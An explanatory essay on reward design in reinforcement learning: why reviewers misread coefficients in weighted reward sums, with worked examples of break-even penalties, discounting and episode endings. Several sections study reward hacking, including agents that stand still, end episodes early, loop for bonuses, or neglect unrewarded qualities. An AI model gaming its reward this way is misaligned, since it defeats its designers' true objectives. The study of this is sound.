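# Why reviewers misjudge the relative weights of combined reward terms

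## How a reward function adds up its terms, and what a reviewer sees

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. An agent, which may control a robot, a car or a game character, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A person has to write the reward function, the rule that produces this number. Very often it is a weighted sum, such as points for distance covered, minus points for energy used, minus a large penalty for a collision. People who read such a sum tend to take the size of each number as a measure of how much that item matters. The training algorithm uses the numbers differently, so a sum that looks sensible can produce a robot that stands still.

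A *policy* is the rule, produced by training, that the agent uses to choose its actions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent from start to end, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Designers usually discount this sum by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The *optimizer* is the learning algorithm, which searches for the policy with the highest expected return ("expected" because chance gives the same policy different returns on different runs). The designer's wishes affect this search only through the expected return. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the goal of maximizing expected return, without the discount, as its first equation.

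### The weighted sum

Written out, the reward at a single step is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a *reward term*, a measured quantity such as speed or energy used. Each w is a *coefficient*, or weight, that multiplies its term before the addition.

A short example comes from the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation page for a simulated four-legged robot on which researchers try out learning algorithms. The robot should move forward. With the default coefficients, its reward at each step is:

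```
reward = 1.0    * healthy
       + 1.0    * forward_velocity
       - 0.5    * sum_of_squared_torques
       - 0.0005 * sum_of_squared_contact_forces
```

"Healthy" means, roughly, that the torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground. The episode ends when the robot stops being healthy, or after 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each. Someone who goes by the coefficients will conclude that staying up and moving forward matter equally, that effort matters half as much, and that contact forces hardly matter at all. The ranges on the same page allow a check:

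| Term | Coefficient | Per step | Over 1,000 steps, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0 or +1 | up to +1,000 |
| Forward velocity | 1.0 | speed in metres per second | +20 for each metre covered |
| Squared torques (eight joints, each from −1 to 1) | −0.5 | 0 to −4 | down to −4,000 |
| Squared contact forces (78 values, each from −1 to 1) | −0.0005 | 0 to −0.039 | down to −39 |

The reading is right about contact forces but wrong about effort, at least early in training. If an untrained policy applies torques at random, uniformly over the permitted range, the effort term subtracts about 1.33 per step on average, which is more than the healthy term can add. Under the two terms with equal coefficients, one metre of progress adds as much reward as one second of staying up. A robot that stays up for the whole episode and goes nowhere collects 1,000 points. Walking 50 metres in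 that time would add another 1,000, minus the effort penalty for the torques.

### Coefficient, size and contribution

Three quantities are easy to merge here. The coefficient is a number in a file. The size and frequency of the term depend on what the designer measures, in what units, and on how the agent behaves. The term's contribution to the return is the coefficient times the term, added up over the trajectory. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, a robotics paper from Sony, set this out in one line. Substitute the weighted sum into the definition of expected return, and what the optimizer maximizes is

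w₁ × E[Σ γ^t f₁] + w₂ × E[Σ γ^t f₂] + … + wₙ × E[Σ γ^t fₙ]

where E means the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. Each coefficient multiplies a discounted total, and the total does not exist until there is a policy to produce it.

A coefficient alone cannot express a term's importance, because it depends on the choice of units. If a designer measures speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second and divides the coefficient by 100, every trajectory earns the same reward as before and the best policy is the same, but the coefficient looks trivial. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a set of preferences which satisfies its axioms fixes the reward function only up to a positive scale factor, so multiplying all the coefficients by ten does not change the preferences they represent. That leaves the ratios between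 coefficients, but a ratio of points per metre to points per unit of squared torque means little to someone who does not know how much of each quantity the agent will accumulate.

In legged robotics, the terms differ in scale by design. According to LeggedGym-Ex's guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, terms for following a command typically pass the error through an exponential, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Penalties typically return squared errors or absolute values, which have no upper limit. This helps explain the coefficients in Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, for a humanoid robot, which range from −5.0 for leaning away from upright to −0.0002 for motor torques. If the torque term is a sum of squares and ten joints each exert 30 newton metres, the term equals 9,000, and its coefficient reduces that to a penalty of 1.8 points a step. The term for following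 the commanded velocity has a base coefficient of 1.0 and, if it takes the usual exponential form, can add at most 1 point a step at that setting.

How often the agent receives a reward term matters as much as the term's size. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes simulated arm movements in which the agent earns a bonus for success. In a tracking task, the agent could earn the bonus many times within one trial, and smaller bonus coefficients worked better. The researchers suspect that the accumulated total was the reason. But the relative weights did not always matter much in these experiments. Without an effort penalty, varying the distance coefficient across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. With an effort penalty, the balance was delicate, because too large an effort coefficient made the agent fail at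 the task.

Training logs let a reviewer compare a term's coefficient with what the term contributes. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces a configuration file for the H1, a walking humanoid robot, in which ending the episode by a fall has a coefficient of −200 and following the commanded walking velocity has a coefficient of 1. Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark* prints the log of a training run on the same robot at iteration 15 of 3,000, where the fall penalty contributed −0.2000 and the velocity term +0.0179. If Arm's run used the same coefficients, a ratio of 200 to 1 in the file became about 11 to 1 in the log. The penalty applies once, at the end of an episode, while the velocity term adds reward on each of the about 61 steps before it. Following the commanded turning rate also has a coefficient of 1, but it contributed 0.0058, about a third as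 much as walking velocity.

A term's contribution to the return also doesn't measure its influence on behaviour. A well-trained robot rarely falls, so the fall penalty contributes almost nothing to its return, but the penalty may be why it rarely falls. Behaviour depends on how much of one term the agent must give up to gain more of another. As a term's coefficient changes, the best policy switches at some value, called the break-even coefficient.

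### Who reads the sum, and with what in front of them

A *reviewer*, here, is anyone who judges a reward function by reading it. This may be the designer before training, a colleague reviewing the code, or a stranger reading the published paper. The designer is in the best position, being able to train an agent, watch it and try again. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked research teams how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that answered had written a linear sum and then adjusted the coefficients or the terms by hand until the behaviour satisfied them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a study in which 11 practitioners tuned the coefficients for a simulated moon landing and could rewatch video clips of trajectories as they worked, which a colleague reviewing code can seldom do.

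Language models now set some reward coefficients. *SUN* (2026), a system for training robots, includes a prompt that has a model set them "by semantic role, not performance" before any training run. Maintenance terms that are not critical usually get between 1.0 and 1.5, and they must not outrank the main term for progress or contact. This rule treats coefficients as measures of importance and does not account for the terms' scales. That may do little harm if the scales are similar, and the rule governs only the initial coefficients.

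Several facts that decide what the sum will do are usually somewhere else:

- the environment's dynamics, which determine how much torque a metre of walking costs;
- the set of behaviours open to the agent, including those that nobody has thought of;
- the discount factor;
- the rules for ending an episode.

A reviewer could look up some of these. The Farama Foundation's page gives the ending rule and the step limit, but not the discount factor. In Isaac Lab, the software behind Arm's run, the configuration file holds the coefficients and names of the terms, but their formulas are in a separate file, Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*. The discount factor, 0.99 in Arm's tutorial, is in the learning algorithm's settings. So someone reviewing a change to one coefficient may see none of the quantities needed to interpret it. Readers of papers are often worse off. Of ten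 driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the ending conditions and the length of a time step. They had to write to the researchers about the other nine.

The dynamics and the available behaviours are harder for a reviewer to see, because no file lists them in a form that a person could read off. In Bowling and colleagues' formal account, a goal ranks histories of what might happen without reference to the environment, and the environment then limits which of those histories can happen. A reward function expresses such a ranking, and its consequences depend on which histories the environment allows.

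### Wrong weight or wrong term

A *degenerate optimum* is a policy that scores best under the written reward but defeats the reward's purpose, such as standing still to save energy. To recognise one, a designer needs a *task metric*, which measures what the designer wants and is separate from the training reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between a proxy reward and the true objective, and counts a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective.

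A bad policy may also arise because the optimizer failed to find a better one. To check, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the faulty trajectory and of the same trajectory with the fault removed and as little else changed as possible. If the faulty trajectory earns more, the reward function probably encourages the fault, but if it earns less, the optimizer's failure is the more likely cause.

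When the reward function is at fault, either its weights or its terms may be wrong. A designer can find out which by changing only the coefficients and retraining. The weights were wrong if some setting produces the intended behaviour, and a term is wrong or missing if no setting does. Setting a coefficient to zero or reversing its sign should not count as reweighting, since that removes the term or turns it into its opposite.

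Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built examples of rewards with a wrong term and rewards with a missing one. In one example, the reward measured average speed, although the aim was a short commute for every driver. Larger models learned to stop a car on the slip road so that it never merged. Average speed rose because traffic on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the driver on the slip road was stuck. Changing the coefficient on average speed is unlikely to help, because blocking the car still raises it. In another example, the reward for a simulated epidemic policy left out political cost, which amounts to being indifferent to it. Pan and colleagues list one of their four misweighted rewards as lowering true performance, compared with four of the five rewards whose terms were wrong, missing or too narrowly measured. These nine hand-built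 cases cannot show how often each fault does harm in real projects. One of the misweightings listed as harmless is also hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which longer training on an Atari reward that underpenalized jerky movement lowered the true score.

Other evidence suggests that the problem lies in the weights rather than the terms. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports on reward functions that a language model wrote for a racing game. Nearly all of them, including those that trained poor drivers, could reach near-perfect correlation with a successful reward function once the researchers adjusted the coefficients. But that correlation was measured on trajectories already collected, and a newly trained agent may reach states they don't cover, so a full test still requires retraining.

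It is harder to show that no reward function will work. Ishihara and colleagues tried five hand-written reward functions for getting a wheeled, six-legged robot to stand up, and all five failed, but they decline to claim that no reward function could do it. Theory can sometimes help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that include some credit for being well placed to earn reward later, as if that were itself the goal. In its example environment, even a small amount of this credit leads to severe misalignment, so reducing the term's coefficient is a poor repair and the term has to be removed.

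A reviewer has to judge whether the right terms are there and whether the coefficients will balance them as intended. The second judgement seems to go wrong systematically. One explanation is that reviewers misread a coefficient as a degree of importance, and would do so even if they had all the facts. The other is that the page leaves out facts they need to judge the balance. Both may contribute. If omission is the whole problem, reviewers who also see the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and a log of each term's contribution should judge well. If they still go by the coefficients, the fault lies at least partly in how they read. It is harder to tell which explanation applies to designers, because they can look up nearly everything except the behaviour that training will produce.

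## How an optimizer trades one term against another

Take an invented delivery robot with three options for each job. It can decline, drive fast or drive carefully. A fast trip takes 40 steps and crashes 5% of the time. A careful trip takes 120 steps and crashes 0.1% of the time. The reward function adds 10 points for a delivery and subtracts 0.1 for each step and P for a crash, where P is a coefficient that the designer still has to choose. To keep the sums short, suppose that a trip with a crash lasts as long as any other and delivers nothing, and ignore discounting. The expected returns are then:

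```
decline:    0
fast:       0.95  * 10 -  40 * 0.1 - 0.05  * P  =   5.5  - 0.05  * P
careful:    0.999 * 10 - 120 * 0.1 - 0.001 * P  =  -2.01 - 0.001 * P
```

With P = 50, fast driving returns 3 points and is the best option, even though the robot crashes on one job in 20. This may surprise a reviewer who sees that a crash loses as many points as five deliveries earn. Raising P, the natural fix, cannot make careful driving best, because a careful trip loses 12 points to the step penalty and a delivery earns only 10. The problem is the step coefficient of 0.1, which looks like the least important number in the sum. At P = 100, the robot still drives fast, for a return of 0.5. At P = 110, fast driving returns 0, and above that value the robot does best to decline every job.

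Halving the step cost to 0.05 changes the returns to 7.5 − 0.05P for fast driving and 3.99 − 0.001P for careful driving. The robot now drives fast when P is below about 72, drives carefully from there up to 3,990, and declines the trip above that. With a crash penalty of 200, it therefore drives carefully at a step cost of 0.05 but never leaves the depot at 0.1. A reviewer can't judge whether 200 is a sensible penalty without knowing the other coefficients, the trip lengths and the crash rates.

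### Marginal trade-offs and break-even coefficients

The *marginal trade-off* is the rate at which the agent, given its current behaviour, can exchange one term for another. If the robot now drives fast, switching to careful driving takes 80 more steps per job and avoids 0.049 crashes, or about 1,630 steps for each crash avoided. At 0.1 points a step, those steps lose 163 points, but each avoided crash also brings in a delivery worth 10, so careful driving scores higher once the crash penalty P exceeds about 153. At 0.05 points a step, the threshold falls to about 72 (82 − 10). The figure of 1,630 depends on the streets and the robot's brakes and is not in the reward function.

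At a *break-even coefficient*, two policies earn the same return. Write F_i(A) for the expected total of term i under policy A. Setting the returns of A and B equal and solving for the coefficient on term j gives

w_j = Σ w_i [F_i(A) − F_i(B)] / [F_j(B) − F_j(A)]

where the sum runs over all the terms except j. Every other coefficient enters the formula, along with the totals of every term under both policies, and those totals are unknown before training. Ishihara and colleagues remark that no systematic procedure exists for tuning the weights, and the formula gives an idea of what such a procedure would have to know.

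The designer would also have to know which policies to compare. At the original step cost, fast and careful driving break even at P = 153, but this doesn't matter in practice because declining is better than both from P = 110. A designer who compared only the two ways of driving could do the arithmetic correctly, set P to 200 to be safe, and get a robot that refuses all work.

### Why behaviour jumps

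Each of the robot's options is a point whose coordinates are its expected deliveries, steps and crashes. Declining is at (0, 0, 0), fast driving at (0.95, 40, 0.05) and careful driving at (0.999, 120, 0.001). If the robot chooses among them at random for each job, its expected totals are weighted averages of these points, so the achievable totals fill a triangle with the three options at its corners. The return is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by its coefficient. Because this function is linear, a mixture's return is the weighted average of its options' returns and cannot exceed the highest of them. Some corner is therefore always best, and a mixture can match it only when the options in the mixture tie, as they do at a break-even coefficient.

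The same geometry holds for any task with finitely many states and actions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe each policy by its discounted visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies, which never act at random. Each reward term's total is a linear function of these counts, so the achievable totals also form a polytope. The coefficients set a direction, and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the optimum at the same corner, but at some angle the optimum jumps to another corner. Karwowski and colleagues show this in an example with two states and two actions, where the trained policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

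This is why a wide range of weights can give the same policy while a small change elsewhere gives a different one. With the step cost at 0.05, raising P from 71 to 72 makes the robot's trips three times as long and its crashes 50 times rarer, but raising it from 72 to 3,900 doesn't change the robot's best policy. This may also be why changing the distance coefficient a thousandfold hardly affected the simulated arm movements, though nobody has checked. Researchers who train agents on several objectives call the weights at which the best policy changes "corner weights", and *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses them to decide which weights to train on next.

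A switch between policies is hard to see in the return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that the return of any one policy, plotted against a weight, is a straight line, and that the best achievable return is the upper edge of all these lines. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is continuous and piecewise linear in the weights. So at a break-even coefficient, the slope of the best return changes but its value does not jump. The delivery robot's best return is about 3.92 both just below and just above P = 72, while its crash rate falls from 5% to 0.1%. A designer who tries several values of P and plots only the return could easily miss this change.

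Some policies are not optimal under any weights, even if no other single policy is better on every count. Suppose the robot could also drive at a moderate speed, taking 80 steps and crashing 3% of the time. Fast driving would still take fewer steps, and careful driving would still crash less. But choosing between fast and careful driving by coin toss also takes 80 steps on average and crashes only 2.55% of the time, so it scores higher than moderate driving under any coefficients that reward deliveries and penalize crashes. This mixture can't score higher than the better of its two parts, so at least one of them always scores higher than moderate driving. If moderate driving crashed only 2% of the time, it would be the best policy for crash penalties from about P = 57 to P = 95, with a penalty of 0.05 per step.

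The survey gives a similar case from mining. Equipment can go to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less of each. The owner may well prefer the mixed site, to keep different clients content, yet no pair of weights may select it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the same point with a simpler problem, a choice among slot machines that each give several kinds of reward. Weighted sums fail to find some machines that no other machine beats on every count. These cases complicate the test for telling a wrong weight from a wrong term, because the sum includes every quantity the owner cares about, but no coefficients work when those quantities are added linearly.

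Behaviour can also change smoothly as the weights change. The argument from corners assumes finitely many states and actions, but a robot that can apply any torque within a range has infinitely many actions. The boundary of its achievable totals may be curved, in which case the best policy can move gradually along it. Suppose a walking robot earns v points a second for walking at v metres per second and loses a × v² for effort. Its best speed is 1/(2a), which changes smoothly with a. If it also loses 0.25 points a second whenever it moves, the best speed still falls smoothly as a rises to 1, where the robot walks at half a metre per second and its total is zero. For any larger a, its best policy is to stand still. Real tasks probably contain both kinds of change, so a designer who has seen the speed change gradually over three adjustments can't be sure that it will do so on the fourth.

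### The shadow price of a limit

Often the designer has a limit in mind rather than a trade-off. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a navigation task with three such limits. The agent should look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. To use a weighted sum, the designer has to replace each percentage with a penalty, but can't tell from the percentages how large the penalties should be. If the penalties are too low, the agent ignores the requirements, and if they are too high, it neglects reaching its goal.

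The designer needs the *shadow price* of the limit, which is the amount by which the best achievable return, excluding the penalty, would rise if the limit allowed one more unit. Suppose the delivery robot may crash on at most 1% of jobs, at a step cost of 0.05. It does best within the limit by driving fast on about 18% of jobs, picked at random, and carefully on the rest. Allowing one more crash would let it switch about 20 careful trips to fast ones, each worth 3.51 points more, so the shadow price is about 72 points per crash. This is also the penalty coefficient at which fast and careful driving score equally. A fixed penalty below 72 cannot enforce the limit, because the robot gains more by exceeding the limit than it loses to the penalty.

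The shadow price depends on the other coefficients and on the environment. At a step cost of 0.1, it is 110 points per crash, because the best way to stay within the limit is then to drive fast on a fifth of jobs and decline the rest. Suppose instead that the step cost stays at 0.05 but the robot moves to a town where the careful route takes 200 steps and nothing else differs. Careful driving now returns −0.01 − 0.001P, so declining is always better, and the shadow price rises to 150. With a penalty of P = 100, the robot drove carefully in the old town, but in the new one it drives fast and crashes 50 times as often. A reviewer comparing the code for the two towns would find no difference.

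Knowing the shadow price would not entirely solve the problem. At P ≈ 71.6, fast driving, careful driving and every mixture of them score the same, so nothing in the total reward favors the mixture that crashes on 1% of jobs. Just below that value the robot crashes on 5% of jobs, and just above it on 0.1%. Fixing the penalties at their shadow prices does not usually give the policy that respects the limits, because that policy may have to act at random, while a weighted sum always has a best policy that is deterministic. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that fixed penalties are enough a "scalarization fallacy". The exception is a limit close to the highest or lowest value that can be reached, where a single term dominates.

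Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple task in which no linear combination of the rewards produces the desired policy. *Position* (2025), a paper on penalties in deep learning, gives a one-variable example in which every penalty coefficient produces a solution that either breaks the limit or stays well inside it and does worse on the main objective. The delivery robot's loss is modest. Careful driving on every job earns 3.99 points before crash penalties, against 4.63 for the mixture that uses the whole crash allowance, and many designers would gladly accept the lower score for fewer crashes. The loss could be much larger in a task where the only policy within the limit that doesn't mix behaviors is to do nothing. Some training methods take the limit as input and adjust the penalty during training.

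### Activities that get no effort

Economists studied a closely related problem in pay schemes before most of this work on reinforcement learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who pays a worker for measured results in several tasks. The worker chooses an effort t_i for each task, bears a personal cost C that depends on all the efforts, and earns a commission α_i on each measured result. In the simplest version, where the measurement equals the effort plus some noise, a worker who puts effort into every task must satisfy

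α_i = ∂C/∂t_i for every task i

This means that the commission on each task equals the cost of a little more effort on it. If the worker can move attention freely between tasks, so that the cost depends only on total effort, then that extra cost is the same for every task, and the commissions must be equal too. If they differ at all, the worker puts no effort into the task with the lower commission.

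Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without these. They prove that the best linear pay scheme is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. With any bonus, however small, the builder would attend only to finishing on time. A fixed wage avoids this because they assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and up to that point will divide their attention as the homeowner asks.

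That remedy does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Training does not encourage good work that the reward leaves out, and if every trajectory earns the same reward, it does not favor any policy over another. The comparison of marginal rewards still applies, however. An agent with 100 steps to divide between sweeping, at 1 point a step, and dusting, at 0.9 points a step, earns the most by sweeping for all 100. Someone who reads the coefficients as degrees of importance would expect a nearly even split.

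A nearly even split would be right if the agent dealt with the dirtiest places first, so that the payoff from each activity grew with the square root of the time spent on it. With the same coefficients, 1 and 0.9, the best division would then be about 55 steps of sweeping and 45 of dusting. The reader's intuition therefore fits activities with diminishing returns. Most chores are like that, which may be why the intuition feels natural. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other, and find that the case for paying a commission is stronger when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier.

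Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which the reward covers. Every quality gets some effort if the first bit of effort on each is productive enough; otherwise the agent may abandon a quality completely. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unrewarded quality than would be ideal for the person it works for. The paper reports no experiments.

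Wang and Huang also claim that a quality inside the reward gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is lower than the weight the person would give it. This is wrong as stated, because it considers each weight alone, while the agent's division of effort depends on the weights relative to one another. Suppose three qualities matter equally to the person, with weight 1 each, and the reward gives them weights of 0.9, 0.1 and zero. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent acts on a blend of the two sets of weights, and an equal blend gives 0.95, 0.55 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 62% of its effort into the first quality, where the ideal is a third. That quality gets nearly twice its ideal share despite being underweighted, because the reward underweights the other two even more.

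### When a proxy reward can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise condition under which training on the wrong weights can make a policy worse by the right ones. The proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward is the one that captures what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward.

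Their introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 under the true reward, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. This pair of rewards is unhackable, meaning that no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less under the true reward. The pair becomes hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined value of the other two rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3, for example, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom, but earns 1 proxy point instead of 2. The proxy is the same in both cases, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by reading it more closely.

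The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Over the set of all policies whose choices depend only on the current state, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable in only two cases, when one reward rates all policies as equal or when both rank them in the same order. Both returns are linear functions of the visit counts, so if they rank policies differently, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds for only the nearly optimal policies, or only the nearly deterministic ones. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

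So if a designer gets one coefficient slightly wrong, the resulting pair is usually hackable. Whether that matters is another question. Suppose the right crash penalty for the delivery robot is 500 and the designer writes 400, with a step cost of 0.05. Compare driving carefully on 90% of jobs and fast on the rest with driving carefully on half the jobs and declining the rest:

| Policy | Return at P = 400 | Return at P = 500 |
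|---|---|---|
| Careful on 90% of jobs, fast on 10% | 1.98 | 1.39 |
| Careful on 50% of jobs, declining 50% | 1.80 | 1.75 |

The two penalties rank these policies differently, which makes the pair hackable. But driving carefully on every job is the best policy under both penalties, so training with the penalty of 400 does no harm if the optimizer finds the best policy.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so it counts a policy with low proxy return and high true return as evidence against the proxy, even when training is very unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated.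 Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict. With careful driving as the base policy and a true penalty of 500, a written penalty of 400 does not lead to hacking under this definition, but a written penalty of 50 does, because the robot would then drive fast and lose 17.5 points per job by the true reward.

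### Possible errors and frequent errors

These results prove that a reviewer can misjudge a weighted sum and show how it happens, but they don't measure how often. The numbers for the delivery robot are invented so that the crash penalty fails. With a step cost of 0.05 from the start, a designer who chose any P between 100 and 3,000 would have got a careful driver without any calculation.

Karwowski and colleagues come closest to measuring how often optimizing a weighted sum harms the true objective. They generated small environments by computer, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They blended each pair in varying proportions, which is equivalent to changing the weights in a sum of two terms, then trained on the blend and treated one of the original functions as the true reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, harder optimization first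 raised the true return and then lowered it. That figure describes random rewards in artificial environments, whereas people copy coefficients from earlier projects, watch the result and adjust. This could make bad weights much rarer than in these experiments, or could preserve an old mistake in a new environment.

The theory also assumes an optimizer that finds the best policy. Real training may produce a worse one, so the measured switch in behaviour may be more gradual than predicted or happen away from the calculated break-even value. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses established benchmarks whose reward functions are already written, so the people who judge reward functions may have had little practice at finding break-even values.

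The mathematics also can't show whether reviewers go wrong because they treat coefficients as measures of importance or because they lack the facts. Given the trip lengths and crash rates, almost anyone could work out the delivery robot's choice with a pencil, but whether they would think to do so when the crash penalty already looks severe depends on how people behave.

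## How episode length, discounting and early endings change a term's weight

The earlier calculations for the delivery robot left out the discount factor, which can change the best policy. Without discounting, careful driving was best with a step cost of 0.05 and a crash penalty of 200. If each job is a separate episode with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the 10 points for a delivery count for only about 3, because they arrive at the end of a 120-step trip. The step costs are spread over the whole trip, so they shrink less, from 6 points to 3.5. Careful driving then returns about −0.5, and the robot does best to decline every job. With a discount factor of 0.999, careful driving returns about 3 and is again the best policy.

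No coefficient changed in this example. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair, because together they determine which of two trajectories has the higher return.

### A small cost at every step

If an agent pays a cost c at each of T steps, the discounted total is

c + cγ + cγ² + … + cγ^(T−1) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

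As T grows, this approaches c/(1 − γ), which is 100 times c at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times c at γ = 0.999. For a cost of 0.1 per step, the totals are:

| Steps | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 63.2 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 1,000 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the discounted total of a constant per-step penalty about six times as large over 1,000 steps, although a reviewer sees a change of less than 1%. Without discounting, that total grows in proportion to episode length, but at 0.99 it barely grows after the first several hundred steps.

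### Ending early

Suppose a walking robot loses 0.1 points per step for effort and earns no other reward. The episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls, which ends it immediately and subtracts 20 points. Whether this penalty is enough to deter falling depends on the discount factor γ, though it looks ample at 200 times the step penalty. At γ = 0.99, the robot does better to stay up, because it loses only about 10 points over the whole episode. At γ = 0.999, staying up loses about 63 points, so the robot does best to fall on the first step. Agents in games and simulations have ended episodes early in this way.

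Putting off the fall by one step adds 0.1 points of effort penalty, but it also discounts the 20-point fall penalty once more. At γ = 0.99, the extra discounting reduces the fall penalty by 1%, or 0.2 points, so waiting another step is always worthwhile. At γ = 0.999, it reduces the penalty by only 0.02 points, so waiting another step lowers the return. But when fewer than 224 steps remain in the episode, the discounted effort penalty for staying up to the end totals less than 20 points even at γ = 0.999, so a robot that can observe the time does better to stay up.

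The effect of ending an episode early depends on the sign of the reward for continuing. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ends an episode when the character falls. The paper describes this as a way of shaping the reward, because the character gets zero for the rest of the episode. Falling therefore lowers the character's total reward if the remaining steps would have added to it, but raises the total if they would have reduced it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this result for idealized agents, which avoid death if rewards are positive and seek it if rewards are negative.

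So adding the same number to the reward at every step can change the best policy. If every episode has the same length, the addition raises all returns equally. But if the agent can end the episode, the addition also changes how much it gains or loses by doing so. An extra 0.2 points per step would change the walking robot's reward from -0.1 to 0.1 per step, and the robot would then do best to stay up at any discount factor, even with no penalty for falling.

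The four-legged Ant's bonus for staying healthy is of this kind, but the penalty for random torques is larger than the bonus. Early in training, falling sooner therefore raises the return unless the robot is also moving forward. Using less torque also raises the return. The coefficients don't show which of these the optimizer will find first, because that depends on the learning process.

### Going round in circles

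An agent can also gain by never finishing. Murphy gives the example of a soccer agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win.

Suppose an agent can collect a bonus of 1 point now and again every 20 steps forever. The bonuses are worth 1/(1 − γ^20), which is about 5.5 points at γ = 0.99 and about 50 at γ = 0.999. If the agent can instead finish the task at once for 10 points, finishing is the better policy at γ = 0.99, but not at γ = 0.999. A designer might well raise the discount factor to make the agent plan further ahead, and so make looping for bonuses the best policy. A finishing bonus of 51 would prevent this at γ = 0.999, but without discounting or a step limit, no finite bonus would be large enough.

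A step limit helps less than expected, because an agent can still collect 50 bonuses in a 1,000-step episode, worth about 32 points in total after discounting at γ = 0.999.

The distance to the finish also matters. If the finish is 60 steps away, its 10 points are worth 5.47 at γ = 0.99, slightly less than the loop. If it is 80 steps away, looping forever beats going straight to the finish at every discount factor below 1, because a low discount factor makes the distant 10 points nearly worthless and a high one makes the repeated bonuses add up. In that case, the designer has to change the coefficients or redesign the bonus.

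### The length of a time step

The agent also receives a per-step term more often when steps are shorter. If the Ant's steps were half as long, staying up for 50 seconds would earn 2,000 points instead of 1,000, and each metre forward would earn 40 instead of 20. A one-off bonus or penalty would stay the same size, so it would count for half as much relative to these terms. If the episode limit stayed at 1,000 steps, the episode would last only 25 seconds.

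Changing the control frequency can change the balance between reward terms, because only some per-step terms adjust automatically to the length of a step. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, mention two kinds of reward that are common in robotics: the distance travelled since the last step, and the distance between the end of a robot arm and its target. If steps are half as long, the robot travels half as far per step, so the total for distance travelled stays the same. The total for distance from the target roughly doubles, because it is counted twice as often.

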